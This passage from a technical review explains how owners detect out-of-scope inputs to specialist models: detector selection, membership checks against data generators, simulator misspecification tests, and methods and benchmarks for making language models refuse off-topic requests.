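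With both VGG-13 and the transformer, scores based on class probabilities were best at catching ordinary misclassifications. With VGG-13, energy and the largest logit did well on datasets close to the training data, while scores based on neighbours, class prototypes or distance to the decision boundary did better on more distant ones. Different scores worked well with the transformer, including one based on gradients. A model's owner can use these results to make a shortlist, but would need to know how strong the next shift will be to choose from it. The study did not cover gradual drift over time, and it evaluated the scores with summary measures rather than at fixed thresholds.

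The ranking of methods changes with the data. OpenOOD tested methods for ordinarily trained networks on hard foreign inputs. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score was best, with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for the softmax probability and 0.75 for ASH, which removes most of a network's late-layer activity before scoring. On ImageNet, ASH was best at 0.78, and the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.71, below the softmax probability.

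### Choosing a detector with local labels

A detector that works well in one domain can be worse than useless in another. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) kept one CLIP model fixed and changed only the images and the list of classes. In the table below, the foreign inputs were photographs of plants for the natural-image test, and three tissue types left out of the known classes for the colon-tissue test.

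| Score | Natural images, AUROC | Colon tissue, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| MCM | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Energy | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The softmax score's AUROC of 0.30 means that it rates a known tissue as more foreign than an unseen one 70% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because unseen tissue types are much closer to the known classes than plants are to most objects. But a harder task should push the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. The score may fall below 0.5 because the model confuses some known tissues with each other, which lowers its confidence, while each unseen tissue strongly resembles a single known type.

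Wisell and Sekeh's remedy is to measure each detector on a small labelled sample from the new domain. If a detector has an AUROC of A on that sample, its weight is

w = max(0, 2A − 1).

A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 gets a weight of 0.6, and one with an AUROC of 0.30 gets a weight of zero. In the full system, SABRE, three small language-model agents select the detectors to run on each image, summarise the results and manage the weights.

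On one colon dataset, averaging all nine detectors equally gave an AUROC of 0.69, and weighting them using a labelled sample gave 0.79. SABRE scored 0.76 while running an average of 2.6 detectors per image, but choosing detectors at random with the same weights scored 0.77. The improvement therefore comes from the labelled sample, and the agents' choices did not measurably improve accuracy here. An owner could also use the sample to pick a single detector, and the best one scored 0.80, higher than any of the combinations.

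Fifty labelled images were enough to rule out the four detectors that ranked known and foreign tissue in the wrong order. This is plausible because, with 25 known and 25 foreign images, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 is about 0.06. The same sample could not reliably distinguish a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 from one at 0.75. Selection also cannot help when every detector fails, as happened on stomach tissue from another source, where none exceeded 0.55.

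A bigger limitation is that half of the labelled images were foreign and showed the same three unseen tissue types as the test images. The experiment shows that an owner who already has examples of the relevant foreign inputs can choose a good detector, but not that the detector will work well on a tissue type nobody has collected.

In-scope examples are easier to get. *SPARC (2026)* adjusted industrial inspection detectors to a new site using two, four or eight pictures of normal products. With eight pictures, AUROC still improved on average when three of them actually showed defects, but the detectors began to get worse at locating defects with fewer than three defective pictures.

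### Detectors that update themselves

Owners would like the detector to learn from its own traffic so that they don't have to label any inputs. Some detectors store the inputs they score as most foreign and compare later inputs with them. Balachandran shows how this can fail when foreign inputs are rare and arrive in bursts. Between bursts, the detector mistakenly stores unusual in-scope inputs. It then scores similar inputs as foreign and stores those too.

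Let ρ be the share of stored examples that are mistakes, and suppose the next addition is a mistake with probability a + bρ. If b is below 1, the share settles at

ρ* = a / (1 − b).

Balachandran measured b at about 0.95. With a = 0.045, only 4.5% of the first additions to a clean store are wrong, but the store eventually becomes 90% wrong. In his experiments, such stores became more than 90% in-distribution when foreign inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the traffic, and the average AUROC fell by 0.16. Choosing what to store by comparison with a reference set that the traffic cannot change kept the share of mistakes at about 11% or less in the main experiments.

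Even a careful method can't fully tell drift from contamination without labels. Suppose a gate may refuse at most 10% of in-scope inputs, and originally 1,000 of every 10,000 inputs had scores in the top range. One day, 1,450 do. The same unlabelled traffic could arise in two ways. Every input could be in scope and the scores could have drifted, or 500 inputs could be out of scope and look exactly like the 950 oddest in-scope ones.

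To respect the 10% limit in the first case, the gate can refuse only 1,000 of the 1,450. In the second case it must then behave the same way, so it catches at most 69% of the foreign inputs. Balachandran's general formula for this ceiling is

α / (π + α(1 − π)),

where α is the permitted false rejection rate and π is the foreign share of the traffic. His own label-free method for resetting the threshold came close. It kept false rejection within the limit in all 1,695 drifted test cases, and its median detection rate was 67% of what a perfectly calibrated threshold would have achieved.

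### Controlled deployments

These benchmarks have limited relevance to a specialist model in a factory where the camera is fixed, the lighting is constant, and inputs such as pencil sketches never appear. The proportions of altered and foreign pictures in the mixed benchmarks are also arbitrary, so a 15-point fall there does not predict a 15-point fall on a production line. Restricting the inputs removes many shifts before any detector has to deal with them, and a mediocre detector may be good enough for those that remain.

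But the argument depends on conditions staying fixed. Breast screening is a highly standardised use of imaging, yet Google's system still needed its threshold recalibrated when it went live. Devices age, suppliers update software, and owners retrain models. A controlled setting makes a low failure rate more plausible, but the owner still has to measure that rate, even with a good benchmark score.

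### What to measure locally, and how often

The most useful number is the false rejection rate on inputs that a person has confirmed are in scope, measured separately for each site and device. The sample must come from all the traffic, including inputs the gate refused. For a gate meant to refuse 5% of in-scope inputs, an owner could check 50 confirmed inputs a week and investigate if the gate refused seven or more. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 1% of weeks and detect a rise to 26% in about 99% of weeks. It would miss a rise to 8% in nine weeks out of ten, so detecting small drifts takes several hundred inputs, collected over a longer period.

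The system can track the overall refusal rate continuously because measuring it requires no labels. In the worked example with 2% out-of-scope traffic, the new camera would raise the rate from 6% to 27%. A surge of out-of-scope inputs could also raise it, so a jump should lead someone to label a sample rather than trigger an automatic threshold reset.

False acceptances are harder to count because they are rare. The gate with 2% out-of-scope traffic accepts 9,390 inputs, of which 80 are foreign, so a reviewer who checks 500 accepted inputs at random would find about four. A test set of realistic foreign inputs for that site gives a steadier estimate of the detection rate, but only for the kinds of input it contains. Reviewers should add to it any new kind they find among the accepted inputs.

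An owner should repeat both tests before putting a new device, site, preprocessing step or retrained model into use. Between such changes, how often to test depends on traffic and on how serious an error would be. At 10,000 inputs a day, the gate in the worked example would refuse about 2,050 extra valid inputs daily after the camera change, so a weekly check could miss more than 14,000 refusals before anyone noticed. At a clinic with 20 patients a day, the gate would refuse about 30 extra valid inputs in a week.

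## Checking inputs against a known data generator

Local tests only estimate how often a gate fails. When a program generated the training data, the owner can sometimes replace the detector with an exact check of whether that program could have produced the input. This check has no threshold to tune and no score that drifts, but it works only for some kinds of input. Passing it also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the model can still be correct on some inputs that fail.

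### A grammar with at most six operators

The simplest case is a grammar. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, define a small language of arithmetic programs with one input, x. An expression E takes one of three forms:

E → x | f(E) | E ∘ E

Here f is sin, cos, exp, log or square root, and ∘ is +, −, × or /. An expression can have at most six operators, counting both functions and arithmetic signs, and it cannot contain numbers.

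A gate can decide whether an expression belongs to the training support in three steps:

1. It parses the expression with the rules above and refuses if the parse fails, as it does for "x + 2".
2. It counts the operators and refuses if there are more than six.
3. It runs the expression on inputs between −10 and 10 and refuses if valid outputs are too rare, because Voigt and colleagues discarded such programs. The expression log(x − x) fails here, since zero has no logarithm.

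The rules allow about 12.6 million expressions, and Voigt and colleagues ended up with about 7 million programs. If the owner defines scope as whatever the generator can produce, a gate that repeats the generator's steps makes no false rejections or false acceptances, however rare out-of-scope inputs are.

The owner may also be able to compute how likely each expression is. Voigt and colleagues list every program instead of drawing them at random, but suppose a generator makes a random choice whenever it needs an expression. It picks x with probability 0.5, each of the five functions with probability 0.04, and each of the four signs with probability 0.075. If the result has more than six operators, it starts again. An attempt stays within the limit with probability 0.896, so, leaving aside the filter in step 3,

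P(expression) = 0.5^(number of x's) · 0.04^(number of functions) · 0.075^(number of signs) / 0.896.

The expression sin(x) × x − exp(cos(x)) has three x's, three functions and two signs, which gives a probability of 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 20 million.

| Expression | Operators | Decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | 1 | Accept | 0.022 |
| sin(x) × x − exp(cos(x)) | 5 | Accept | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
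| Six nested sines | 6 | Accept | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Seven nested sines | 7 | Refuse | 0 |
| (x + exp(x − x)) + exp(x − x) | 6 | Accept | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| x + 2 | Does not parse | Refuse | 0 |

All four accepted expressions are in the support, but their densities (here, probabilities) differ enormously. In a million draws, sin(x) would appear about 22,000 times, while six nested sines would almost certainly never appear. A training set made of those draws therefore lacks most of the inputs that the gate accepts.

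These probabilities are exact, unlike those of a learned density model, but a probability cutoff is still a poor rule for refusing inputs. Expressions with six operators make up about 2% of draws, and so many different ones are possible that each is extremely improbable. A cutoff would refuse nearly all of them, although they are in scope.

The last two rows of the table show the same function, because exp(x − x) equals 1. The gate accepts one and refuses the other because it checks how an input is written. An owner who cares what the function computes would have to determine whether "x + 2" equals some permitted expression, which a parser alone can't do.

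Designers of generators often change the density on purpose without changing the support. In *Learning Advanced Mathematical Computations from Examples*, Charton, Hayat and Lample (2020) trained networks to predict whether a system of differential equations is controllable, meaning that it can be steered by adjusting some of its variables. More than 95% of their random systems were controllable, so they discarded controllable ones until the two kinds were equally common. If the original share was exactly 95%, each uncontrollable system became ten times as likely as before, and each controllable one about half as likely. To compute a system's new probability, the model's owner has to know whether it is controllable, which is what the network is supposed to predict.

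### Where exact checking stops

Checking the support can also require solving the problem. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to integrate functions. They generated problems in three ways:

- **Forward:** draw a random function, ask the algebra program SymPy to integrate it, and keep it if SymPy succeeds.
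- **Backward:** draw a random function with up to 15 operators and differentiate it. The derivative is the problem and the original function is the answer.
- **By parts:** draw two functions F and G with derivatives f and g. If the integral of fG is already known, the rule ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG gives the integral of Fg.

The backward method is fast because differentiation is easy. But to decide whether it could have produced a given problem, a gate must find a function with at most 15 operators whose derivative is that problem, which means integrating it. Consider

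(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1),

which is the derivative of arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). The network found this answer, but the commercial programs Mathematica and Matlab did not. On a sample of 500 backward problems, Mathematica solved 84% with a limit of 30 seconds each. A gate that used it to test membership would have refused the other 16%, even though the generator had produced every one of them. The network solved 99.6% of the same sample when it could propose ten answers to each problem.

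Checking that the problem parses is not enough either. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 169 sin(4x)/x. It is short and grammatical, but its integral needs a special function that the network never learned, so none of the three methods could have paired it with an answer.

The same difficulty affects the grammar of arithmetic programs. Voigt and colleagues give their network 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs, and it has to write a program that reproduces them. A gate would receive only the pairs, not the program. It could run all 7 million programs and look for a match, but a matching program would already be the answer, so the owner would no longer need the network. Each additional operator multiplies the number of possible expressions by about 20, so with a limit of ten operators the search would cover more than a trillion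 of them.

For both tasks, checking the answer is easier than checking the input. A system can differentiate a proposed integral, or run a proposed program on the pairs, and release only answers that pass. For 3,000 problems, Welleck and colleagues needed about 5 minutes to check one proposed integral per problem, and more than two hours to check 50 per problem. Correct answers to out-of-scope problems also pass, so an owner who wants the specialist to stay within its scope still needs to check the inputs.

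### Models tested across generators

Lample and Charton also tested whether a network trained on problems from one generator could solve problems from another. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 50 proposed answers was right.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
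| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Each network was nearly perfect on its own kind of problem, but the forward and backward networks did badly on each other's. The backward generator tends to make long problems with short answers, while the forward generator tends to make short problems with long answers. According to Lample and Charton, the backward network learned that integration usually shortens an expression, which is false for forward problems.

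Some of these failures probably come from low density rather than a gap in the support. The backward generator could produce the simple problem x³ sin(x), but it almost never would. The integral, x·cos(x)·(6 − x·x) + 3·sin(x)·(x·x − 2), takes 12 operators if 6 is written as 5 + 1, which is within the generator's limit. The backward network failed on similar problems, such as x⁵ sin(x).

The forward network also solved some problems outside the support of its training data, which by construction contained only functions that SymPy can integrate. It correctly integrated x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x tan(x) + 1 and other functions that SymPy could not. An exact membership gate would have refused these problems and discarded correct answers.

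Some training distributions let a network generalize far beyond the inputs it was trained on. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained networks to compute the eigenvalues of symmetric 5-by-5 matrices. Networks trained on the most common kind of random matrix were 100% accurate on that kind, but at most 39% accurate on six other kinds. Networks trained on matrices whose eigenvalues followed a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values, were 100% accurate on all seven. Networks trained only on matrices with positive eigenvalues were at most 5% accurate on matrices that could also have negative ones.

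Charton argues that these results rule out the idea that transformers merely interpolate between memorised examples. With 8-by-8 matrices, only about 0.4% of the Laplace training examples had all positive eigenvalues, yet the network was 100% accurate on two of the three test sets made up entirely of such matrices and 97% accurate on the third. But the training set had 36 million examples, so about 140,000 of them were all-positive matrices. This is therefore better evidence that a network can cope with a shift in density than that it can handle inputs outside the support of its training distribution.

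Welleck and colleagues tested the integration network trained on all three kinds of problem and found many failures well inside its training range. It integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly but not 17 cos(83x), and 26x⁴² but not 88x⁴².

| Problems | Within the training range | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems with 1 to 15 operators | Yes | 1.6% |
| a·cos(bx), with a and b up to 100 | Yes | 28.2% |
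| a·x⁴², with a up to 100 | Yes | 45.5% |
| Sums of two simple functions that the network can integrate separately | Yes | 29.2% |
| Random problems with 20 operators | No | 10.7% |
| Random problems with 35 operators | No | 59.2% |

The network did better on random problems with 20 operators, which are outside the support of its training distribution, than on simple cosines inside it. A gate that counted operators would reject the random problems and accept the cosines.

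A confidence threshold would not have helped much. Welleck and colleagues collected 500 proposed answers to each of a set of simple exponential problems. The network gave its top answer an average probability of 0.94 on problems where all 500 answers were wrong, and 0.92 on problems where at least one was right.

A property of the input can sometimes predict failure much better than whether the input came from the training generator. Charton trained a network to invert 5-by-5 matrices, and it was 89% accurate on new matrices from the same generator. Most of its errors were on matrices with a high condition number, which measures how much small errors grow during inversion. Refusing every matrix with a condition number above 62 would have kept 99.0% of the correct answers and removed 89.8% of the wrong ones. The system would then answer about 89% of inputs, and its error rate on those would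 be about 1.3%, down from 11% on all inputs. Every test matrix came from the training generator, so a membership check would have caught none of these errors. A similar rule may not be available for less mathematical specialist models, because this one relies on a well-understood theory of why the problem is hard.

### Changing the density and changing the support

Voigt and colleagues separate the two kinds of shift more carefully than the earlier work, using two measures of distance between programs. Syntactic distance compares the programs' structure by breaking each into small fragments. Semantic distance compares the shapes of the curves they compute. For example, x and √(x × x) have different structures but compute the same function for positive inputs.

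The density experiment used three training sets, each containing a million programs drawn from the same 7 million. The semantic set favours programs with unusual behaviour, the syntactic set favours programs with unusual structure, and the diverse set samples evenly across distinct behaviours and includes different ways of writing them. Separate networks were trained on each set and tested on 1,000 unseen programs from each of the three. Results are reported as pass@1, the percentage of problems for which a single attempt gives a program that matches the target on all 1,000 input-output pairs, averaged over five runs.

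| Training set | Semantic test | Syntactic test | Diverse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 30.5 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Syntactic | 13.2 | 18.4 | 15.5 |
| Diverse | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

The semantic network lost about two thirds of its accuracy when the test distribution changed, even though the training generator could have produced every test program. The diverse network was less accurate than the semantic one on the semantic test, but its accuracy was almost the same on all three tests. An owner who controls the generator can therefore make a specialist more robust by sampling training examples more evenly, though this somewhat lowers its best-case accuracy.

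In the support experiment, Voigt and colleagues found the centre of each space and trained only on programs from the 80% closest to it. They then compared accuracy on unseen programs from the same region with accuracy on programs from the outer 20%.

| How the regions were divided | Pass@1 inside | Pass@1 outside |
|---|---|---|
| By structure | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| By behaviour | 13.1 | 13.1 |

New structures reduced accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, which is the relative drop of "over 30%" in the paper's abstract. New behaviours made no difference to accuracy. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the network can combine familiar pieces of code to produce a curve it has never seen, but has trouble writing code with an unfamiliar structure.

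These results show that membership is a poor guide to competence. One network's accuracy fell from 30.5% to about 10% when the density changed within the support, while another's fell by less than a third or not at all outside the training region. A parser for the full grammar would have accepted every program in both experiments. A later section considers whether a specialist's skill outside its scope means that it has a hidden capability.

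Distance from the training examples was more informative. When the test distribution differed from the training distribution, the problems the networks solved were closer on average to a training program than the ones they failed. On the diverse test, where nearly every problem had a close neighbour in the training set, solved and failed problems showed almost no difference in distance. A gate could not use this syntactic distance directly, because measuring it requires knowing the target program.

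Larger networks were more accurate, but each equal gain required multiplying the computing power by a constant factor. Neither larger networks nor more attempts closed the gap for new structures. With ten attempts per problem, the networks solved 41.6% of problems inside the region and 30.5% of those with new structures.

The networks almost always wrote grammatical programs, so a syntax check would have caught few errors. With ten attempts, the diverse network found a correct program for 47.1% of the diverse test problems. A system that ran each program and released only those matching all 1,000 given pairs could answer those problems and abstain on the rest.

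The networks were small, with at most eight layers, and wrote their answers without intermediate reasoning. Larger models that reason step by step might cope better with new structures. In a harder version of the experiment, Voigt and colleagues kept only the shortest program for each behaviour and trained on 100,000 examples. The relative drop for new structures grew to 56%, but accuracy was only 0.4% even inside the region, so the 56% matters less than the drop in the main experiment.

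### Simulators and real measurements

Many scientific specialist models learn from simulated data and then receive real measurements. A simulator has no grammar to parse, and even if it could produce a given measurement, finding the settings and random numbers that would do so may be impossible. The model's owner therefore has to use a statistical test but, unlike most owners, can generate as much calibration data as they want.

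Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, developed such a test for networks that estimate a simulator's parameters from data, such as an epidemic's infection rate from daily case counts. To train such a network, the owner repeatedly draws parameters from a prior distribution, simulates a data set with them, and has the network recover the parameters. A summary network first reduces each data set to a fixed-length list of numbers, and an inference network turns these into a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters. If the simulator describes reality poorly, the real data may have summaries that never occurred in training, and the posterior can then be badly wrong without any visible sign.

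The test compares the summaries of real data with those of simulated data:

1. During training, an additional term in the loss pushes the simulated summaries towards a standard normal distribution.
2. After training, the owner computes summaries for many new simulated data sets and for the real ones.
3. The test measures the difference between the two groups with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
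4. To set the threshold, the owner repeats the comparison with simulated data in place of the real data, and takes the value that 95% of these comparisons stay below.

If z stands for a real summary and w for a simulated one, the discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(z, z′) + average k(w, w′) − 2 · average k(z, w),

where k measures similarity and the averages run over all pairs, including each summary paired with itself. Suppose there is only one summary number and k is exp(−distance²/2). A single real data set with a summary of 0 has an MMD² of 0.16, and one with a summary of 3 has 1.43. About 95% of simulated data sets would be below 1.04, so the test flags only the second. Fifty real data sets that all had a summary of exactly 0 would again give 0.16, but fifty simulated ones would typically give about 0.01. The test would therefore flag the batch, although it would not flag any of its members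 alone.

The test worked well on a model of human reaction times. When 10% of the responses were fast guesses, which the simulator did not include, the MMD rose from 0.45 to 2.68, and the network's posterior moved far from a reference computed by a slower, more reliable method. However, a larger MMD does not always mean a larger error. For a network trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, the digit 9 had the highest MMD of the five unseen digits but the smallest error.

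The test can detect only differences that affect the summaries. Schmitt and colleagues show this with a network that estimates the two means of a two-dimensional normal distribution, a task for which two summaries are enough. With two summaries, the MMD rose when the means came from a different prior, but not when the data had the wrong variance or contained foreign noise. With four, it rose in all these cases. The two-summary result resembles domain feature collapse, since the task did not require the network to keep information about the variance. But the wrong variance and the noise also harmed the four-summary network's estimates more, so a summary that makes a problem detectable can also make the model more vulnerable to it.

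The test is also weak when the owner has few real data sets. Schmitt and colleagues applied it to a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany and created three faulty versions by leaving out a part of the model. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected the faults as follows:

| Part left out | One data set | Two data sets | Five data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of public health measures | 99.8% | 95.8% | About 100% |
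| Errors and delays in case reporting | 78.9% | 80.4% | About 100% |
| Infected people who have not been detected | 63.1% | 69.0% | About 100% |

Germany's reported cases from March and April 2020 passed the test easily, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because Germany's one epidemic gave them only a single data set, and with a single data set the test would have missed the third fault more than a third of the time.

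Schmitt and colleagues point out that a network can also do badly when the real data fall in a narrow region that the simulator covers but rarely samples, because few training examples come from there. Simulating more data from that region could fix this, whereas a better simulator might not.

Standard software now includes these checks. In *BayesFlow 2*, Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) describe a Python library that offers the MMD method and can also compare real and simulated summaries using other detection scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance. They recommend at least two to four times as many summaries as parameters. The network with four summaries for two means is at the lower end of that range, so following the advice makes problems easier to detect, perhaps with some loss of robustness.

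Kühmichel and colleagues call the handling of mismatches an active field of research and describe several options. An owner can add outliers to the simulations so that the network learns to tolerate them, but this makes it somewhat less accurate on clean data. It probably also makes similar outliers harder to detect, because they become part of the training distribution. If the test flags a data set and the owner can compute how probable the data are for given parameters, they can correct the network's posterior by reweighting its samples, or use a slower method such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which does not rely on a trained network. When that method converges, it gives the correct posterior for the assumed model, but this does not help if the model describes reality poorly.

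## Teaching language models to refuse off-topic requests

An owner who narrows a general language model to one job has no exact way to check whether a request is in scope, because no grammar or simulator produces the requests that people type to a chatbot. The model's uncertainty is a poor substitute, because the model can often answer an off-topic request well. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant in clinical research software that should only answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, the answer may be correct and still breach regulations. Better confidence estimates would not help, because they only measure how likely the answer is to be correct.

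*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) uses "out of scope" differently, for questions that a retrieved document seems to cover but does not answer. Unlike off-topic requests, which may have good answers, these questions are on topic but cannot be answered from the document.

VALID and Polysemantic Dropout, described earlier, add a separate check to a language model. An owner can also try to make the model itself refuse off-topic requests.

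### Methods for narrowing a model

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several methods in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They divided tasks into allowed and rejected ones, usually with 2,048 training prompts for each group, and then tested the models on new prompts from both groups and on tasks that neither group contained. The methods were:

- Prompting. A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation, names the allowed tasks and tells the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. The other methods keep this prompt too.
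- Fine-tuning. The model trains on correct answers to allowed requests and on "I cannot answer that" for rejected ones.
- Preference training. For each request, the model gets both a real answer and a refusal, and learns to favour the appropriate one.
- A probe. The language model does not change. A small classifier reads its internal activations, averaged over the request at every layer, and decides whether to accept.
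- A disruptive loss. This method, called Circuit Breakers, was first developed to block dangerous requests. It leaves the model's internal representations of allowed requests alone and scrambles those of rejected ones.

If h is the original representation of a request and h′ the new one, the disruptive loss is ‖h′ − h‖² for an allowed request and max(0, cos(h′, h)) for a rejected one. Suppose h is (3, 4) for a rejected request. Leaving it unchanged gives a loss of 1, moving it to (4, 3) gives 0.96, and moving it to (4, −3), at a right angle to the original, gives 0. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and the model often outputs the same token repeatedly. Yunis and colleagues counted this broken output as a refusal, so an owner would have to replace it with a readable message.

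In one experiment, the six allowed tasks were analysing sentiment, detecting toxic language, summarising, completing texts, writing stories and continuing dialogues. The rejected tasks in training were solving maths word problems and working out the result of a described program. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy on the classification tasks and word overlap with a reference answer on the others.

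| Method | Allowed requests refused | Rejected training tasks refused | Unseen tasks refused | Quality on allowed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 10% | 70% | 42% | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0.46 |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Disruptive loss | 10% | 100% | 79% | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning, then disruptive loss | 7% | 100% | 54% | 0.46 |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | Not reported |

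Every trained method refused nearly all requests of the kinds it had learned to reject, so the methods differ mainly on unseen tasks. The figures for unseen tasks are rough because only two categories remained for the test: question answering and Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests such as writing a recipe. Alpaca probably contains some requests to write a story or summarise a text, which this specialist should accept, so refusing every Alpaca request would not be ideal.

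When Yunis and colleagues swapped the groups and allowed only maths and programming, the model refused 28% of unseen tasks with prompting, 52% with fine-tuning, 78% with preference training, 96% with the disruptive loss and 93% with the probe. With the probe, it now refused only 4% of allowed requests. In both experiments, the model trained with the disruptive loss refused the same share of allowed requests as the prompted model (10% and 16%). This makes sense because the loss preserves the model's behaviour on allowed tasks, including its mistakes.

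If off-topic requests were rare, the probe's 19% false rejection rate in the first experiment would make most of its refusals wrong. If 200 of 10,000 requests were off-topic and resembled the unseen tasks, the probe would refuse 182 of them along with about 1,860 allowed requests, so only one refusal in eleven would be correct. Preference training would refuse fewer of the off-topic requests, 108, but only about 98 allowed ones.

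### Variety in the refusal examples

After fine-tuning on refusals, the model refused 28% of unseen tasks, compared with 42% with the prompt alone. This is probably because all the refusal examples involved maths or programs. The model could fit them by learning to refuse those two kinds of request, without learning to refuse everything outside the six allowed tasks. Outlier exposure has the same weakness.

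Further experiments support this explanation. Yunis and colleagues allowed only sentiment analysis and increased the number of rejected tasks while keeping the total at 2,048 refusal examples. Fine-tuned models became much better at refusing unseen tasks. The disruptive loss had an advantage when the examples covered few tasks, but lost it as the number of tasks grew. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked fairly well with as few as 128.

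The refusal examples also have to include requests both close to the model's task and far from it. The training methods could restrict a model to one kind of summarising, such as summarising news articles, if the refusal examples included other summarising tasks. But when the examples included only those tasks, models trained with the disruptive loss were very poor at refusing entirely different requests, while models trained with preference training did quite well.

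Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe, and using the disruptive loss when varied examples are hard to get. The disruptive loss is difficult to tune because small changes in the number of training steps can greatly change the result. The probe needs a large enough model, and did badly on smaller versions of Llama. Users who deliberately try can get around every method, though some methods fail less often than others.

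### Relying on instructions

Many owners will try a system prompt first because it needs no training. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *OffTopicEval* to measure how well models follow system prompts. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and tested them on 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. The prompts were much more detailed than those in the previous experiments. Each listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, gave a standard reply for out-of-scope requests and included examples.

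Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions and 3,351 MMLU exam questions, which were off-topic for all the assistants. It also received versions of the exam questions rewritten to look as if they belonged to its job. The table shows some of the English results.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
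| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

A detailed prompt was enough for the two best closed models, at least on these questions. Most open models missed the majority of disguised questions. Mistral caught about three quarters of them but also refused more than a quarter of in-scope questions.

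The plain questions were all multiple-choice and the in-scope questions were not, so a model may have refused some plain questions because of their format. Models could therefore refuse off-topic requests written in a user's own words less often than these rates suggest. Format might also help explain the odd result that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused disguised questions far more often than plain ones.

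Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before answering. The results were mixed, though they conclude that reasoning makes models worse at refusing. With thinking, average refusal of plain off-topic questions fell from 70% to 50%, while refusal of disguised ones rose from 17% to 23%. The 32-billion-parameter model's refusal of plain questions fell from 97% to 38%, but the 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 82% to almost 100%, and its refusal of disguised questions rose from 24% to 93%.

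A reminder to focus on the system prompt can help a model refuse many more off-topic questions. When Lei and colleagues added one after each question, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised off-topic questions instead of 4.2% and still accepted 98.3% of in-scope ones. But the same reminder cut Gemma-3's acceptance of in-scope questions from 73.7% to 37.1%, so an owner has to test any reminder on allowed requests as well.

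Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses it to make models that handle both images and text refuse questions outside a chosen subject. In 41 of 48 settings, steering did better than fine-tuning on 200 examples. A prompt describing the model's role produced almost no refusals in some settings. Lei and colleagues had less success with a simpler form of steering. They tested two assistants on each of three small models, and in four of the six cases the assistant still answered more than half of the disguised off-topic questions.

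### Tracking features across layers

The probe needs examples of off-topic requests. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) avoid this need in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* by learning what in-scope text looks like inside the model. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a language model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary, which here contains about 16,000. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "business acquisitions".

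The method works as follows:

1. For each layer, the system averages the features over the text, removes those that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest.
2. From in-scope examples, it counts how often each feature in one layer occurs with each feature in the next. These counts give p(j | i), the estimated probability that feature i leads to feature j.
3. For a new text, it averages −log p(j | i) over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. A high average means that the text looks foreign.

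For example, if 5% of the pairs that start with a stock market feature end with a company earnings feature, that pair contributes 3.0 to the average. A pair that made up 0.1% would contribute 6.9. The score does not use the model's confidence in its answer, so it can flag an off-topic request that the model would answer correctly.

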